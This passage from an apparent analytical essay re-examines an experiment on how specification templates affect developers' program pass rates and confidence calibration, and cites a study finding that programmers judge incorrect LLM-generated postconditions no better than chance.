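The paper gives less attention to a larger change, which occurred in the light-template group. On a five-point scale of pass rates, that group rose from 2.55 to 3.96 after the revision. The full-template group rose from 3.71 to 4.13, and the group with no template only from 2.13 to 2.33. The light-template programs went from passing about 40% of the tests to about 70%, nearly catching up with the full-template ones.

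If these figures are right, the finding that a light template barely helps applies only to the first version of a program. Revising the specification may have given participants a second chance to notice missing rules, while those without a template had nothing to revise. The experiment wasn't designed to test this.

### How far developers trust the code

The participants also predicted how well their programs would do on the hidden tests. The gap is the prediction minus the result, so a positive gap means overconfidence. The predictions here are calculated from the published gaps and mean failures.

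| | Predicted pass rate, first version | Actual pass rate | Gap in points | Gap after the revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No template | 58% | 35% | +22.78 | +22.73 |
| Light template | 46% | 40% | +5.65 | −17.43 |
| Full template | 43% | 66% | −22.20 | −18.22 |

The full template replaced overconfidence with almost as much underconfidence, although Onagh and Nayebi describe it as improving calibration, the match between confidence and results. The light template produced the most accurate predictions of the first version.

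The gap between participants' predictions and their programs' actual results shifted by 45 points between no template and the full template. About 31 points came from better programs and 14 from more cautious predictions. In the light-template group, predictions rose after the revision but the programs improved by more, so caution doesn't explain that group's swing. Underestimating a program is usually the safer mistake, but developers lose time if they keep checking code that already works.

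The hidden tests may also explain some of the overconfidence. A participant without a template could write a program that fits the task text and reasonably expect it to pass, without knowing which "typical working hours" the researchers had in mind.

Developers may approve wrong rules if a model writes the missing ones for them to review. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026) showed 86 Python programmers short functions from HumanEval, each with a model-written postcondition, and asked whether the postcondition was correct. The programmers judged 74% of the correct postconditions accurately but only 49% of the incorrect ones, which is no better than guessing. Their confidence was about 4 out of 5 in both cases.

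One of the functions returns the sorted, unique elements that two lists have in common. The incorrect postcondition looks plausible but requires the result to keep repeats from the first list. For [1,1,2] and [1,4], it requires [1,1] and rejects the right answer, [1].

Explanations in plain language didn't help overall. Programmers were less accurate with inaccurate or incomplete explanations than with exact ones, yet those who read the poor explanations were more confident than those who had none (4.25 against 3.99). All of them had the function's description and only had to compare it with a line or two of code. A developer reviewing rules for an unwritten requirement would have no description to check them against.
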